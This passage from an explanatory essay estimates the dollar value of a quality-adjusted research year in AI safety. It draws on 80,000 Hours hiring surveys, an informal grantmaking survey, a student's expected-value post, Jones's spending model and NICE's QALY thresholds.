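| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $500,000 to $19 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000 to $1 million | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

Between 23 and 27 people answered each question. The median for a senior hire tripled in a year while the average fell from $8.2 million to $7.4 million, which mostly shows how much a few answers can change the results. The wording of the question also changed. In 2017 the leaders imagined that the person had not been available to hire for another three years, while in 2018 they imagined that the person had to stop working. Many of the hires weren't researchers, since typical junior roles included events organizer and web developer.

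80,000 Hours recommends against relying on the numbers. Its article *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much* (2019) says that most leaders seem to have answered after a couple of minutes' thought. They could easily picture losing a colleague, but found it harder to picture how they would adjust or what they would do with the money. Some organizations could also raise funds whenever they wanted to expand, so their high answers may reflect how little another donation was worth to them rather than how much the employee was worth.

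Replacing a recent hire also means repeating the hiring process. If that process takes a month of senior staff time worth $100,000 (an illustrative figure), keeping the person is worth $100,000 more than finding someone similar. This helps explain why organizations that put a high value on their staff hired slowly. It also makes the answers a poor guide to field-building, because a course or prize supplies people whom employers still have to find and train.

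The QARY formula makes no deduction for supervision, so a program can earn QARYs for bringing in many weak researchers even if the time their mentors spend on them is worth more than their work. Another of 80,000 Hours' illustrations shows how much supervision can matter. Suppose one employee produces work worth $150,000 a year and another $110,000, and each takes up $100,000 of a manager's time. The first adds $50,000 and the second $10,000, so someone 36% more productive is worth five times as much.

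In the 2018 survey, eighteen people also said how much Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) should pay to add a new person able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median was $2.5 million, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were $350,000 and $8.2 million. 80,000 Hours warned that the answers depend on what respondents thought the money would otherwise fund. Some may have pictured a cut to that year's grants for effective altruism and the long-term future, and others a cut to global health spending thirty years later, which someone focused on AI would mind much less.

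A later, less formal survey, *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, produced a far lower figure. A blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment to value various goods in units of one extra technical researcher from a program like MATS. Across fifty usable responses, the median value of $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker was eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to publishing a price for a QARY, though it is the price of a researcher.

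The blogger offers this estimate only as a very rough starting point. One reader asked whether the unit was a year of someone's work or a whole career. Another found the policy results implausible because respondents had valued a five-point improvement in US AI policy at only about $8.1 million. A third noted that $100,000, the blogger's rounded figure, was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a MATS cohort. Someone replied that the last person admitted is probably weaker than a typical graduate, and that others have usually already paid for part of that person's training, so the comparison doesn't show that MATS returned four times its cost.

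To turn these figures into a value per QARY, an evaluator must decide what the researcher works on. The next table assumes an average scientist at peak productivity who never leaves the field. At the 20% discount rate, a whole career counts as 4.5 years.

| Source of the figure | Dollars | Discounted years | Per QARY, relevance 1 | Per QARY, relevance 10 | Per QARY, relevance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
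| Forethought's budget | $317,000 | 1 | $317,000 | $32,000 | $3,200 |
| 2018 survey, safety researcher | $2,500,000 | 4.5 | $560,000 | $56,000 | $5,600 |
| Grantmaking survey, extra researcher | $125,000 | 4.5 | $28,000 | $2,800 | $280 |

The results run from $280 to $560,000, so they aren't enough to choose between a bar of $1,000 and one of $10,000. Most of the spread comes from relevance. An evaluator who accepts CAIS's topic weights and expects new researchers to work on topics like trojans should use the column for relevance 10, which gives $2,800 to $56,000. The Student Group passes at the top of that range but not at the bottom.

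The discount rate matters less. In the 2018 survey, the median leader would have traded one hire now for two hires two years later, which implies a discount rate of about 29% a year in CAIS's terms. At that rate, a career counts as 2.9 years, and the values in the two career-based rows rise by about half.

### From reduced risk to dollars

A research year can also be valued by the harm it might prevent. In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a first-year university student estimated what they could achieve by entering the field in 2029. The student expected 3.6 working years before very capable AI ended the need for the work. Because a new researcher produces less than an experienced one, these years count as about 1.7 years of average work, out of roughly 15,000 for the whole field.

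The main assumptions are a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 5% fall in that risk for each doubling of the field's total research. Only 30% of the career's effect counts, because someone equally good might otherwise have filled the post. The student counted 90 billion people at stake, including future generations. By this estimate, the career would do as much good as giving $13.6 million to charities that save a life for $4,000.

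The stated assumptions don't quite lead to this figure. They give

1.7 ÷ 15,000 ÷ ln 2 × 5% × 0.75% × 30% × 90 billion = about 1,650 lives,

which is worth $6.6 million at $4,000 a life. In a comment, the student mentions a 7% fall per doubling, and that would bring the total to $9.3 million. The spreadsheet behind the post may use other inputs.

To use the $13.6 million for QARYs, an evaluator should first divide it by the 30%, because a program's QARYs already exclude research that would have happened anyway and keeping the factor would exclude it twice. That leaves about $27 million for each year of average safety research, or $2.7 million per QARY if the year counts as ten QARYs. Atlas would then be worth about thirteen times its cost.

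A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety has since pointed out that the post attributed a risk estimate of 0.75% to the group, whose 2022 estimate was actually 25%, and cited a forecast from January 2026 that didn't exist. On May 18, 2026, the student added a correction saying that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions about AI imply. The Samotsvety member thought the other inputs looked about right and that the correct risk estimate strengthened the case for safety work.

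Nobody has measured the 5% per doubling, though, and the effect might be negative. One commenter believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. The student suggested modelling this as a 90% chance that each doubling lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected fall is then 8% instead of 10%, which reduces the value by only a fifth, but even odds would reduce it to zero.

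The comparison with global health charities is also about a different choice from the one most AI safety funders face. A high value per QARY is informative for a donor deciding between malaria nets and AI safety, but a funder who has already set aside $1 million for field-building still has to choose among the programs. Several commenters would have preferred a comparison with donations to AI safety. The student had chosen global health to persuade people who doubt that AI is dangerous.

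Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, estimated how much a whole society should spend. The Stanford economist started from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life, which is about 180 times a year's consumption per person. If *s* is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, then

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V,$$

where *η* is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values, this gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the society should spend a little under 2% of its income.

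Jones's full model assumes a baseline risk of 1%, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best course is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. None of these figures include the value of future generations.

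One percent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, hundreds of times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. If Jones is even roughly right, society would gain from spending far more than it does. But he assumed how effective spending is rather than estimating it from research programs, so we can't use his model to estimate how much risk a QARY removes.

Combined with the student's 5% cut in risk per doubling, his value of life would make one more year of average safety research worth about $160 million to about 340 million Americans facing a 1% risk. If each doubling cut the risk by only 0.05%, the year would be worth $1.6 million. If the year counts as ten QARYs, each QARY is worth $16 million or $160,000, and Atlas passes only at the higher value.

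### Thresholds in health care

Health economists have the same difficulty, because society may be willing to pay far more for a year of healthy life than a health service can afford to pay every time. A cost-effectiveness threshold can reflect either what society would pay or what the last part of the budget buys. With a fixed budget, money for a new medicine comes out of other treatments, so the medicine improves health overall only if it produces QALYs more cheaply than the treatments it displaces.

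NICE now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY in England. Economists who have studied the health service's spending estimate that one more QALY costs it about £13,000. If that estimate is right, each QALY gained from a medicine that costs £30,000 per QALY displaces about 2.3 QALYs elsewhere in the health service.

NICE didn't derive the new range from either principle. According to the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations*, ministers now have a limited power to set the threshold. The chief executive of NICE said the new level was meant to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy, and NICE expects it to allow three to five more medicines or uses a year. The threshold is higher for very rare diseases, where NICE can accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY because drugs for so few patients are hard to develop and test.

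An AI safety funder with a fixed budget can work out the most it should pay per QARY from the last purchase it can afford. Suppose each program that CAIS scored can run once, and the funder starts with the cheapest QARYs. About $90,000 pays for the Social, the power aversion prize and the cheaper workshop. The next best purchase is larger awards at the workshop, at $680 per QARY. With $1 million, the funder can also pay for those awards, the Trojan Detection Challenge, Undergraduate Stipends, a scientist and part of a Student Group, which costs $7,000 per QARY. The larger budget raises that maximum about tenfold, although a QARY does as much good as before. Coefficient Giving's commitments to this area have grown about sixfold since 2024, so it should probably accept a higher cost per QARY than it did then, unless the supply of good programs has grown as fast.

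One grantmaker estimated that funding one more alignment researcher costs about $100,000 a year. These researchers are often early in their careers. For a researcher of average ability who spends the year working on trojans, the cost is about $12,000 per QARY if they are weighted as a scientist and $120,000 if they are weighted as a PhD student.

A funder with hundreds of millions of dollars would soon reach the end of the CAIS list. Paying scientists directly can probably absorb more money than any other program on it, so the bar would stay near $6,000 as long as the funder could find people with ten times average ability who would otherwise work on something irrelevant. At that bar, the prize and the stipends would pass and the Student Group would narrowly fail. If the best scientists still available had six times average ability, the bar would be $10,000 and the Student Group would pass.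 If they had only average ability, the bar would be $60,000, and even the MLSS course would be a better use of the money than paying another scientist.
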